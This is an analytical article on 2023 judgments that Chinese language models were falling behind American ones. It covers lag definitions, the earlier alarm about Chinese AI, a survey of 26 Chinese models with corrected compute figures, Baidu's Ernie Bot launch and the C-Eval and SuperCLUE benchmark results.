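# 2023 assessments that Chinese language models were falling further behind

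## What "behind" meant, and what was believed before ChatGPT

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. In 2023, the year after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, a number of Western researchers, think tanks and officials judged that China's models were years behind American ones, and that censorship, American chip controls and weak underlying models would keep them behind. Some of these observers concluded that the United States could therefore regulate AI for safety without giving China the lead. The most prominent example was *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023).

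A few years earlier, prominent Americans had believed nearly the opposite, that China had caught up in AI or soon would. Both beliefs depend on what "behind" means. The word covers several different measurements, and people in the debate often switched between them.

### How a language model is made

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in text from the web, books and computer code. After each batch of predictions, the training program compares them with the real text and slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make better predictions more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

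Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, deals with that weakness. People compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then use its predictions to train the language model to give answers people would rate highly. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, argued in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023) that this use of human input, more than size, separated ChatGPT from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

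The 2023 debate was mainly about three inputs to this process: chips, data and know-how. Chips matter because pre-training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, known as its training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The usual unit is the petaFLOP/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. GPT-4 took roughly 243,000 of these. One processor running at that speed would need about 665 years, so developers run thousands of advanced chips side by side. Chinese labs relied mainly on American-designed chips, and since October 2022 US export controls have restricted which of these China can buy.

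Data here means a large amount of text of decent quality. Developers train on less Chinese text than English, but this turned out to be less of a handicap than it sounds, because a model can apply much of what it learns in one language to another. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did remarkably well on Chinese tasks despite being trained on little Chinese text.

Know-how is the hardest input to observe from outside. Ding thought the principle of RLHF was fairly obvious, but suspected that making it work took a lot of engineering experience that no one could get from published papers. If so, a lab that had read all its rivals' papers could still need many months of trial and error.

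*The Sino-American tech race*, a press article written after GPT-4's release, describes China as having a "triple shortage" of data, hardware and expertise. It leaves open whether the shortage would last. One reason it might not was that the city of Beijing had just promised model-builders 15,880 data sets from 115 state-affiliated organisations.

### Level, trend and lag

The claim that China was short of chips and experience in 2023 did not establish that it would fall further behind, because a country can be far behind and still be catching up. A comparison on one date can show how far behind a country is, but showing a trend takes comparisons on at least two dates or a convincing argument about causes. Writers in 2023 had decent evidence that Chinese models were worse. Their claim that the gap would last or widen rested mostly on arguments about causes, which are much easier to get wrong.

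Lag, the distance measured in time, also comes in two kinds. Backward-looking lag is the time between the leader first reaching a level of performance and the follower matching it. Forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

Suppose a test is scored from 0 to 100. The best American model scores 50 in January 2022 and 80 in January 2023. The best Chinese model reaches 50 in January 2023, so the backward-looking lag is 12 months. If Chinese models then improve by 20 points a year, they will reach 80 in July 2024, which makes the forward-looking lag 18 months.

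The two numbers differ because the two sides improve at different speeds. Let *g* be the gap in points (30 here), *a* the leader's yearly gain (30) and *b* the follower's (20). If progress is steady, the backward-looking lag is *g/a* and the forward-looking lag is *g/b*. They are equal when both sides improve equally fast, and the forward-looking lag is longer exactly when the follower is slower. So on this simple picture, anybody who said in 2023 that China was two years behind and losing ground was implying a forward-looking lag of more than two years.

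Only the backward-looking lag can be measured. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of models whose parameters anyone can download, measures it as the time between a leading model first passing a given score and a follower passing the same score. The forward-looking lag is a forecast, and the commentator scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it depends on assumptions about future computing power, talent and how much AI itself helps researchers. For this reason, people who quote a single figure usually mean the backward-looking lag.

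A lag in time can be measured only for levels of performance that the follower has already reached. In June 2023 Ding put the lag at one and a half to two years, counting from GPT-3's release in 2020 to the first Chinese models that performed as well on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). The lag behind GPT-4, then three months old, could not yet be measured because no Chinese model had matched it.

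Whether a country is behind also depends on what is compared, and most comparisons concern the best model each country can build. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, objects that a country gains economically from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through ordinary businesses, and that China was weaker at this than at research. In 2018, for example, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese share. A country could catch up on the best models and stay well behind in adoption, or the reverse. The 2023 assessments and the alarm that preceded them were mainly about the best models.

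### The alarm of 2017 to 2021

That alarm began with AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind to play the board game Go. It beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Two professors who advised the Chinese government said the matches galvanised the country's politicians, according to CNAS (2017). Commentators called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a surge of research in 1957.

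Two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's State Council issued a national AI plan (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It called for Chinese AI to match the advanced level worldwide by 2020 and for some technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025. By 2030, China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The drafters claimed a world lead in voice and visual recognition and second place in published papers and patents, but conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The admission fits the pattern that Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, in which Chinese policy since 2017 has swung with the country's view of its own relative strength.

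American readers paid more attention to the dates than to the admission. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, went through the timetable at a Washington conference that November. "By 2020, they will have caught up," he said, according to Defense One's report, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). He said the Chinese would be better than the Americans by 2025 and would dominate by 2030. Schmidt was treating government targets as a forecast, and he went further than the plan, whose goal for 2025 covered only "some technologies and applications". *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, endorsed his warning and pointed to Chinese victories in machine-learning contests. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, wanted the United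 States to have a Sputnik moment about China, as China had had about DeepMind.

The fullest statement of the case was *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (2020), by Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. It argued that China was already a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in applying AI and was on course to overtake the United States within the decade. As evidence, it reported that Tencent's WeChat Pay had 900 million Chinese users, while Apple Pay had 22 million American users. Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a 2018 facial-recognition competition, and China owned 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, compared with 116 for the United States. It also cited a projection by the Allen Institute for AI that China would pass the United States in the most-cited half of AI papers, then in the top tenth, and by 2025 in the top hundredth.

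Very little of this bears on language models. The closest item on the list is a Stanford reading comprehension contest in which Chinese teams took three of the top five places. Allison and Schmidt also argued that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power", a few months after OpenAI published GPT-3, which mainly showed how much a language model could improve with more computing power. But they attached a condition to their forecast that has held up better than the forecast itself. They wrote that China's mass of data would give it the advantage if the coming decade was one of applying known methods, but that the United States would have the advantage if the big advances came from new breakthroughs.

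The alarm came with calls for more government spending. Fortune (2020) reported that a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had called for $25 billion a year in federal AI research by 2025, when the White House was aiming for $2 billion in non-military research by 2022. The magazine added that politicians and Schmidt, who had money in AI start-ups and a large holding in Google's parent company, appeared to be stoking fear of China to create urgency. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and Schmidt chaired, suggested in its final report that China was poised to move ahead in producing new AI advances. That summer WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, seemed to some observers to confirm the warning.

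### The early dissent

Not everyone had agreed, and by 2018 Ding was arguing that Western observers mistook the plan's ambitions for achievements. That November, he and two other researchers, Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner, reviewed *AI Superpowers*, a book by the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee. Lee expected China to match or overtake the United States in AI because he thought the hard research was largely over. The remaining work, in his view, was applying deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and China was well placed to do it because it had hungry entrepreneurs and more data than anyone else.

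Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding disputed both halves of this argument in *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (2018). They said deep learning had advanced through a long series of small and medium-sized innovations that showed no sign of stopping, so laboratories doing fundamental research would keep pulling ahead of firms that only applied it. They also argued that data, unlike oil, is useful mainly for particular tasks. Records of what Chinese consumers buy help a company predict what Chinese consumers will buy, but little else. They checked China's $150 billion semiconductor fund, which alarmists often cited, and found that it had invested $12 billion since 2014. Samsung's chip division had made nearly $27 billion in capital investments in 2017 alone.

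In an interview with Vanian (2019) for *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, Ding also objected to people quoting other Chinese statistics without comparing them with American ones. China led in counts of AI patents and papers, but researchers outside China cited the American ones more often. China had a database of over a billion faces, and the FBI had one of more than 640 million. In 2020 the Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued, in Ding's summary, that forecasters had once expected Japan to dominate computing, and that China looked even less likely to dominate AI than Japan had in the 1980s.

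The dissenters were largely right about language models, and for roughly the reasons they gave. The next big advance came from research laboratories and was trained on text from the open web, so China's wealth of payment records and street-camera footage was of little use. That track record is part of why people listened to Toner and Ding in 2023, but it supports the diagnosis better than the forecast. The 2018 argument was about who would make the next breakthrough. Whether China would fall further behind after ChatGPT depended on how quickly its labs could copy a breakthrough made elsewhere, and the earlier dispute had produced hardly any evidence about that.

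### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2023

- **7 October 2022:** The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **10 January 2023:** Chinese rules on AI-generated content take effect.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **16 March 2023:** The Chinese search company Baidu presents its chatbot, Ernie Bot.
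- **11 April 2023:** The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, publishes draft rules for generative AI.
- **April 2023:** Ding and Jenny Xiao publish a survey of 26 Chinese language models.
- **16 May 2023:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies to the US Senate on regulating AI.
- **2 June 2023:** Toner, Xiao and Ding publish their essay in *Foreign Affairs*.
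- **13 July 2023:** The CAC publishes the final, interim version of its generative AI rules.
- **15 August 2023:** The interim rules take effect.
- **31 August 2023:** Baidu opens Ernie Bot to the general public.
- **17 October 2023:** The United States tightens its chip export controls.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- **Late November 2023:** The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open-weight models with 67 billion and 72 billion parameters.
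- **December 2023:** European Union negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act.

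## A survey of 26 Chinese models, April 2023

In April 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published the first detailed English-language study of China's large AI models. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) examined 26 models that Chinese labs had released between 2020 and 2022. Its co-author Jenny Xiao was a political scientist at Columbia University.

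The survey concluded that the top Chinese models were "not far behind" the best in the West. It is directly relevant to how fast Chinese labs could copy an advance made elsewhere, because the largest language models it covered were built in response to GPT-3. Its conclusion largely disappeared from the debate a few months later, after the same two authors, writing with Toner, estimated a larger lag.

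### How Ding and Xiao chose the models

Ding and Xiao picked the models they considered most significant by parameter count and training compute, and did not claim the list was complete. For each model they recorded the developers, funding, data, compute, size, benchmark results, terms of access and any discussion of ethics. They also read Chinese press coverage and online discussion, and interviewed researchers at leading labs, some of whom had worked on the models. They did not report how many people they interviewed and quoted none of them, so readers cannot tell which findings are based on the interviews.

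The 26 models are more varied than most discussions of them suggest. About half handle images or video. The smallest, ConSERT, has 345 million parameters, and its developers trained it on a single chip in a few minutes. The largest, BaGuaLu, has 14.5 trillion and ran on a national supercomputer. Any comparison with GPT-3 depends mainly on the only four that are conventional language models of roughly its size: Huawei's PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0 from the server maker Inspur, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and GLM-130B from Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu.

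### The case for "not far behind"

One of Ding and Xiao's two grounds for their verdict was model size. Language models tend to improve predictably as they grow, so parameter counts can serve as a rough proxy for performance. Chinese labs had quickly passed GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. PanGu-α, with 207 billion, came out eleven months after GPT-3, and Yuan 1.0, with 245 billion, came out seventeen months after it, though Ding and Xiao placed both within a year. Journalists also compared models by size. VentureBeat, a technology news site, suggested that PanGu-α might be "the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3".

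The other ground was benchmark results. An English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, a smaller predecessor of Titan, had set a record on SuperGLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks. NÜWA, an image and video model, had set records on eight tasks, although one of its two developers was Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. Some developers used machine translation to compare Chinese-only models with Western ones. Ding and Xiao acknowledged that such comparisons were difficult and that many of the 26 models had scores only on Chinese tests.

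### Problems with counting parameters

A parameter count measures a model's size but not how much text its developers trained it on. Before 2022 many labs built models that were too big for their training data. In March of that year DeepMind researchers published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, known as the Chinchilla paper after the model that came with it. They worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. The paper led to a rule of thumb that a model should train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. By one of the paper's methods, a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters needs 4.3 trillion tokens. Ding and Xiao noted that the race to build larger models slowed after the paper.

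Parameter counts mislead even more with "mixture-of-experts" models. These contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them, so most of the parameters go unused each time. Alibaba's M6-10T had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, but the survey puts its training compute at 5.5 × 10^21 operations, less than 2 percent of GPT-3's. The same problem arises with models from outside China. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimates that GShard, a Google model of this type, took about one forty-fifth as many processor-years to train as GPT-3. Baidu's researchers were sceptical of the approach. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021), Sun, Wang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no sparse model (one that uses only some of its parameters at a time) that had yet outperformed a dense one, which uses them all.

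The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed lab, announced WuDao 2.0 in the summer of 2021, saying it had 1.75 trillion parameters. English-language coverage called it the largest language model ever trained, and press reports described a single system that could do anything from writing text to predicting how proteins fold. Ding and Xiao found that it was a series of separate models. The language model in the series, CPM-2, had 11 billion parameters in its dense version and 198 billion in its mixture-of-experts version. The image generator, CogView, had 4 billion.

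BAAI said that WuDao 2.0 had set records on nine international benchmarks. Ding and Xiao cautioned that its results on some tests might not be comparable with GPT-3's, because the testers may have worded their prompts differently. No paper clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so outsiders had no good way to assess it. Two years after the announcement, Ding said that nobody talked about WuDao 2.0 any more.

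### Problems with the benchmarks

The benchmark results have a different weakness, which is that they did not always come from the largest version of a model. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes three versions of Huawei's model, with 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 207 billion parameters, but its tables of benchmark scores cover only the two smaller ones. For the largest, the paper reports how well it predicted text and includes samples of its writing.

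This affected later comparisons too. Ding and Xiao list Yuan 1.0 as surpassing PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0. But *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports PanGu-α scores on a Chinese reading test that are identical to those Huawei had published for its 13-billion-parameter version. ERNIE 3.0 had 10 billion parameters, so the two models Yuan beat on that test were each about a twentieth of its size.

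GPT-3 was also an old model, and by 2022 it was no longer the best American one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Google's PaLM at 2.5 × 10^24 training operations, about eight times as many as GPT-3. GLM-130B, the best Chinese entry in the survey, did well against GPT-3 but had mixed results against PaLM. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested the model on BIG-bench-lite, a set of 24 varied tasks. With no worked examples in the prompt, GLM-130B scored 13.3, PaLM 8.1 and GPT-3 4.4. With one example, PaLM's score rose to 37.8 and GLM-130B's to 14.9. The Tsinghua researchers suspected that PaLM's gain came partly from better and more varied training data. "Not far behind" was therefore a reasonable description of the gap with GPT-3, but it understated the gap with the best American model of 2022.

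In most of these tests, the model had to choose an option, fill in a blank or find a phrase in a passage, so its answers were short and checkable. Such tests did not measure how well a model handled open-ended requests from ordinary people, the ability that made ChatGPT popular.

### The compute figures, reworked

Training compute is a better yardstick than size because it reflects both the size of a model and the amount of text it processed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, uses a simple formula for it:

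*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or about 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days. Ding and Xiao give 3,650, or roughly 3.2 × 10^23 operations.

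The survey reported that some Chinese models had matched or passed GPT-3 on this measure, citing Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, but neither example supports the claim.

The survey's figure for Yuan, 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, comes from Wu and colleagues, who multiplied by 8 where OpenAI had multiplied by 6. The higher factor includes extra operations because the chips saved memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. The chips do perform these operations, but the model learns nothing more from them, and OpenAI's figure leaves them out. With a factor of 6, Yuan's total is about 2.7 × 10^23 operations, about 16 percent below GPT-3's. The survey's table lists 4.1 × 10^23, which matches neither calculation. Someone may have copied the digits of 4,095 without converting the unit.

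The survey gives two conflicting figures for the compute used to train ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The table lists 4.2 × 10^22 operations, but the text gives 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, which is about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, or 7.5 times as much. Ding and Xiao attributed the larger figure to Baidu's researchers, who they said had estimated that training Titan would take 2,048 Nvidia V100 chips 28 days. However, the Baidu paper uses that calculation to illustrate what training GPT-3 required. The survey's text therefore gives GPT-3's compute as Titan's, and the lower figure in the table is more believable. Sun and colleagues also warned that their results came from an "insufficiently pre-trained model" that was still in training.

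The survey erred in the other direction with GLM-130B, understating its training compute. It lists 96 Nvidia A100 chips and 4.6 × 10^22 operations, but the Tsinghua team used 96 servers with eight chips each, or 768 chips. They trained 130 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, which comes to 3.1 × 10^23 operations, almost exactly GPT-3's total. Ding and Xiao were therefore right that a Chinese model had matched GPT-3's compute, but that model was GLM-130B, which they had listed at about a seventh of GPT-3's total.

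| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by the formula | Compute in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 207 billion | about 40 billion | 0.2 | 5.0 × 10^22 | 5.8 × 10^22 (table), 6.9 × 10^22 (text) |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 0.7 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^23 (table), 3.5 × 10^23 (text) |
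| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 260 billion | unknown | unknown | unknown | 4.2 × 10^22 (table), 3.1 × 10^23 (text) |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

PanGu-α is the clearest case of a model that was large but poorly trained. According to Ding and Xiao, Huawei stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, roughly 1 percent of the 4.1 trillion or so that the Chinchilla rule calls for. GPT-3 also fell far short of the rule, which nobody knew in 2020, but it was trained on about 9 percent of the recommended amount. Zeng and colleagues, who developed PanGu-α, described its models as "still under-trained" because their error was still falling when training ended.

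The figure of 40 billion tokens is open to some doubt. If Huawei's team ran every training step specified in its paper, PanGu-α would have trained on about 409 billion tokens and used more compute than GPT-3. The lower figure fits the survey's account of an early stop and the Yuan paper's figure for PanGu-α's compute. It also fits the modest results, as the largest version ended training with an error only slightly below that of the 13-billion-parameter version (2.49 against 2.58).

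Ding and Xiao took the early stop in training Huawei's model as evidence that a shortage of compute had held some Chinese models back. Their other example was Alibaba's PLUG, which the company had planned to train on 128 A100s for 120 days before cutting this to 35 days. A shortage probably played a part in Huawei's case, but its paper suggests that priorities did too, since the team moved half of its 2,048 processors to other experiments partway through training.

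On the corrected figures, GLM-130B matched GPT-3's compute a little over two years after OpenAI published its model, slightly longer than the lag of one and a half to two years that Ding gave in June 2023. It also matched GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, scoring 44.8 percent against 43.9. Compute was a better guide to quality than size among the Chinese models, since GLM-130B beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which was twice as big, on all 12 Chinese tasks that the Tsinghua team tried.

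OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the survey came out, too late for the survey to take it into account. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GLM-130B, which makes "not far behind" look much too generous as a description of April 2023. Chinese developers were still scaling up, though. By 2024 Epoch AI knew of 81 models worldwide above 10^23 operations, and Chinese developers had made a quarter of them.

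### Chips, state labs and access

Only 3 of the 26 project teams explicitly said they had trained without Nvidia chips. Ding and Xiao's examples of models trained on domestic hardware were PanGu-α, which used Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, BaGuaLu, which used a Chinese-built Sunway supercomputer, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan. But Baidu had trained Titan on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, so the third team that avoided Nvidia chips was presumably the one behind the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Zidong Taichu, which the table lists as using only Ascend chips. The Sunway machine was among the most powerful in the world, but its processors were made with a rather dated process.

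Some people later argued that export controls would hold China back because of this dependence on Nvidia. The sample could not test that argument, because 22 of the 26 models came out before the controls of October 2022. That timing also means the controls cannot explain why most of these models used less compute than GPT-3.

Ding and Xiao also described an unusual role for the state, singling out three government-backed labs: BAAI in Beijing, Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen. Eleven of the 26 models had at least one of these labs among their developers. Chinese governments had traditionally funded research through grants, but these labs brought together professors, company engineers and public money, and often supplied the computers. Peng Cheng Lab, for example, provided part of the computing power for Titan.

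Ding and Xiao thought this "big science" approach might suit models that were expensive to build. They also reported that a 200-page literature review from BAAI, with nearly a hundred co-authors, was found in 2022 to contain more than ten plagiarised sections. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had handed the writing to graduate students and given them as little as a week per section.

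In January 2023 Ding and Xiao found only four models that were open to the public: Yuan 1.0, GLM-130B, BAAI's WuDao platform and Baidu's Wenxin platform. Applicants for Yuan and GLM-130B had to state their background and how they planned to use the model. So for most of the sample, the published results were the developers' own, and outsiders could not easily check them. GLM-130B was the main exception, because its developers designed it to run on as few as four high-end gaming cards and published their code and training logs.

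Twelve of the 26 projects discussed ethics or governance in their papers or announcements, which was more than many Western observers expected. They mostly covered bias, misuse and environmental harm. In his later interview, Ding said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, got much less attention.

### What a sample ending in 2022 could not show

The last model in the survey came out on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT, so the survey covers how Chinese labs responded to GPT-3 but not how they responded to ChatGPT. It also omits Huawei's successor to PanGu-α, which was published a month before the survey. *PanGu-Σ* (2023) describes a sparse model with 1.085 trillion parameters that Huawei trained over 100 days using only 512 Ascend chips. Huawei trained it on 329 billion tokens, about eight times the reported figure for PanGu-α.

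Ding made the project's most pessimistic observation in June 2023, when he said that he "did not see anything like InstructGPT" among the 26 models. InstructGPT was the RLHF-trained version of GPT-3 that led to ChatGPT. He had also not seen a Chinese paper that applied RLHF to a large language model, but he added that he might have missed something because the survey stopped at 2022.

The dates weaken the observation further. OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, and 19 of the 26 models were already out by then. Four of the remaining seven generated images or video. Chinese labs therefore had only three models in which to show that they had learned the technique, and at most ten months to do so. One of the three, GLM-130B, used a related idea by devoting 5 percent of its training to tasks written as instructions, but it did not use human preferences. The lack of RLHF papers is decent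 evidence that China was behind on this technique in 2022, but little evidence of how long it would take to catch up.

Ding attributed the delay to labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind having more freedom to experiment, whereas researchers at Alibaba and Tencent had commercial targets to meet. It made sense for the Chinese companies to commit people and money only after somebody else had shown that an approach worked. If so, they would usually start late but have a strong reason to move quickly after a success as visible as ChatGPT.

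GLM-130B also suggests that the necessary know-how could be learned and shared. Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua went through more than 30 failed trials and spent months working out why training kept becoming unstable. They then published their failed options along with their solutions, so the next lab to train a model of that size could skip many of the same mistakes.

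## Baidu's Ernie Bot and the chatbot tests of 2023

On 16 March 2023, Baidu presented Ernie Bot, known in Chinese as Wenxin Yiyan, the first prominent Chinese response to ChatGPT. Baidu had released its first ERNIE language model in 2019. The presentation went badly and strengthened the impression that China was far behind. Researchers tested Ernie Bot and its Chinese rivals more systematically later in the year, and their results are better evidence of whether China was far behind than the launch.

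### The launch

Expectations for Baidu were high. Kai-Fu Lee called it "obviously the frontrunner" in China, according to The Edge Singapore, and the company had gained more than $7 billion in market value since the start of the year. Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, had told analysts that Ernie Bot would open to the public in March, according to Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*.

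The Chinese government was more cautious. On 5 March Wang Zhigang, the science and technology minister, compared building a chatbot to playing football. Everyone dribbles and shoots, he said, "but it is not easy to be as good as Messi". He added that China "may still need some time to catch up with OpenAI", as translated in CGTN's *Sci-tech minister* (2023). South China Morning Post's *China’s ‘two sessions’ 2023* (2023) quotes him as saying that the country needed to "wait and see" whether it could get similar results.

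Wang's remarks are good evidence of a gap, because a minister had little reason to invent a Chinese weakness. He thought the underlying principles were the same and the difference lay in execution, which fits Ding's suspicion about RLHF. But he did not estimate how long catching up would take or imply that China was losing ground.

OpenAI released GPT-4 nine days later and gave paying ChatGPT subscribers access the same day. Two days after that, Li spoke for half an hour in Beijing, relying on slides and prerecorded video (Feng and Che, 2023). Fortune (2023) described recordings in which Ernie Bot named a company, wrote a 600-word business newsletter, explained economic theory and composed a poem based on a Chinese idiom. Baidu gave no details of Ernie Bot's size (Zou, 2023). OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size secret but had published the model's scores on many exams and benchmarks.

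Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell as much as 10 percent and closed down 6.4 percent, according to The Standard's *Baidu unveils ChatGPT rival Ernie Bot*. Li had said of the product, "We feel that it is not perfect yet," and explained that Baidu was launching it anyway because of demand, as quoted in Dao Insights' *Baidu stock shares drop following ERNIE chatbot release*.

In March, Baidu limited Ernie Bot to selected users with invitation codes. On 27 March it replaced a planned public livestream about the business version with a closed meeting, saying it wanted to prioritize the more than 120,000 companies that had applied to test the bot. Baidu's shares fell by up to 4.5 percent that morning, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*. The company did not open the bot to the public until 31 August.

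Early impressions came from a small group of invited users and journalists, and independent researchers had trouble getting access. The C-Eval team, which released a Chinese exam benchmark in May, said it was not authorised to test Ernie Bot and publish the results.

### What one poor launch could support

The launch was reasonable evidence that in March 2023 Baidu did not trust its chatbot to perform live or serve the public at scale, but weaker evidence about the model's quality. Feng and Che pointed out that Microsoft and Google had also avoided live demonstrations of their chatbots. Google had particular reason to be cautious, because its parent company's shares had plunged in February after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in a demonstration. The fall in Baidu's shares reflected investors' disappointment relative to their high expectations.

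A single launch, however bad, could not establish a trend, and Baidu was also a poor stand-in for the rest of China. It was the supposed frontrunner in March 2023, but Fortune (2025) describes how it quickly gained users and then met fierce competition. By February 2025, Baidu was reportedly struggling to meet Apple's standards for bringing AI to Chinese iPhones, and Alibaba had confirmed that it was working with Apple.

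### C-Eval: Chinese exams

In *C-EVAL*, Huang, Bai and colleagues assembled 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, from middle-school history to the qualifying exams for doctors and accountants. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. They tested 11 models and published the first results in May 2023.

With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 averaged 66.4 percent, ChatGPT 51.0, and GLM-130B, the best Chinese model, 44.0. GLM-130B trailed ChatGPT by only 1.1 points in the humanities and 2.2 in social science, but by 12.3 in science, technology and mathematics. On a subset of hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions, it scored 30.7, not far above guessing, while GPT-4 scored 53.3. Training on more Chinese text apparently helped a model with Chinese history and law, but not with reasoning.

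A model that saw an exam benchmark's questions during training can recall answers it could not have worked out. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this by avoiding the official national exams, which are widely available online. They instead used mock exams and local school exams, mostly from PDF and Word files, and kept the answers to the main test set private.

Another weakness of the C-Eval ranking was that developers could run their own models and upload the answers. *Leaderboard*, a copy of the ranking from mid-2023, lists Tsinghua and Zhipu's ChatGLM2 first with 71.1, above GPT-4. The submission is dated 25 June, only weeks after GLM-130B scored 44.0. Developers could not copy the answer key, which was private, but they could train heavily on similar exams, and C-Eval's organisers could not see how a submitted model had produced its answers. There is no evidence that Tsinghua or Zhipu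 cheated. But if the score had reflected general ability, China would have overtaken OpenAI in June 2023, which no other test from that summer supports.

*CLEVA* (2023), a platform tested on 23 Chinese models, addresses the leakage problem by using a different set of questions for each round of its ranking.

### SuperCLUE: from multiple choice to conversation

The other main Chinese benchmark, SuperCLUE, came from a group of researchers known as CLUE. On 11 May, the group announced a comparison of ten models (CLUE 2023, translated by Ding), using multiple-choice questions about general skills, academic subjects and distinctively Chinese material such as idioms and classical poetry. The best Chinese model was SparkDesk, from the speech-recognition company iFlytek. It scored 23 percentage points below GPT-4 and 13 below GPT-3.5, the model in the free version of ChatGPT.

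CLUE called this a large gap that was "gradually closing". It had data showing the gap but none showing that it was closing, since SuperCLUE had been out for two days and had no earlier round to compare with. CLUE acknowledged that the question set was small, that many Chinese models were missing, and that multiple choice was a poor way to test open-ended requests.

In July, the group addressed the last problem with *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which added 600 open-ended questions, half of them follow-ups to an earlier question. For each question, GPT-4 compared the tested model's answer with ChatGPT's and either picked the better one or declared a tie. A model's score was the share of questions it won or tied.

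| Model | Developer | Multiple choice (% correct) | Open-ended (% won or tied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 70.7 | 94.6 |
| Claude-instant | Anthropic | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Ernie Bot | Baidu | 56.7 | 50.5 |
| SparkDesk | iFlytek | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| ChatGLM-130B | Tsinghua | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Tsinghua | 57.7 | 36.5 |

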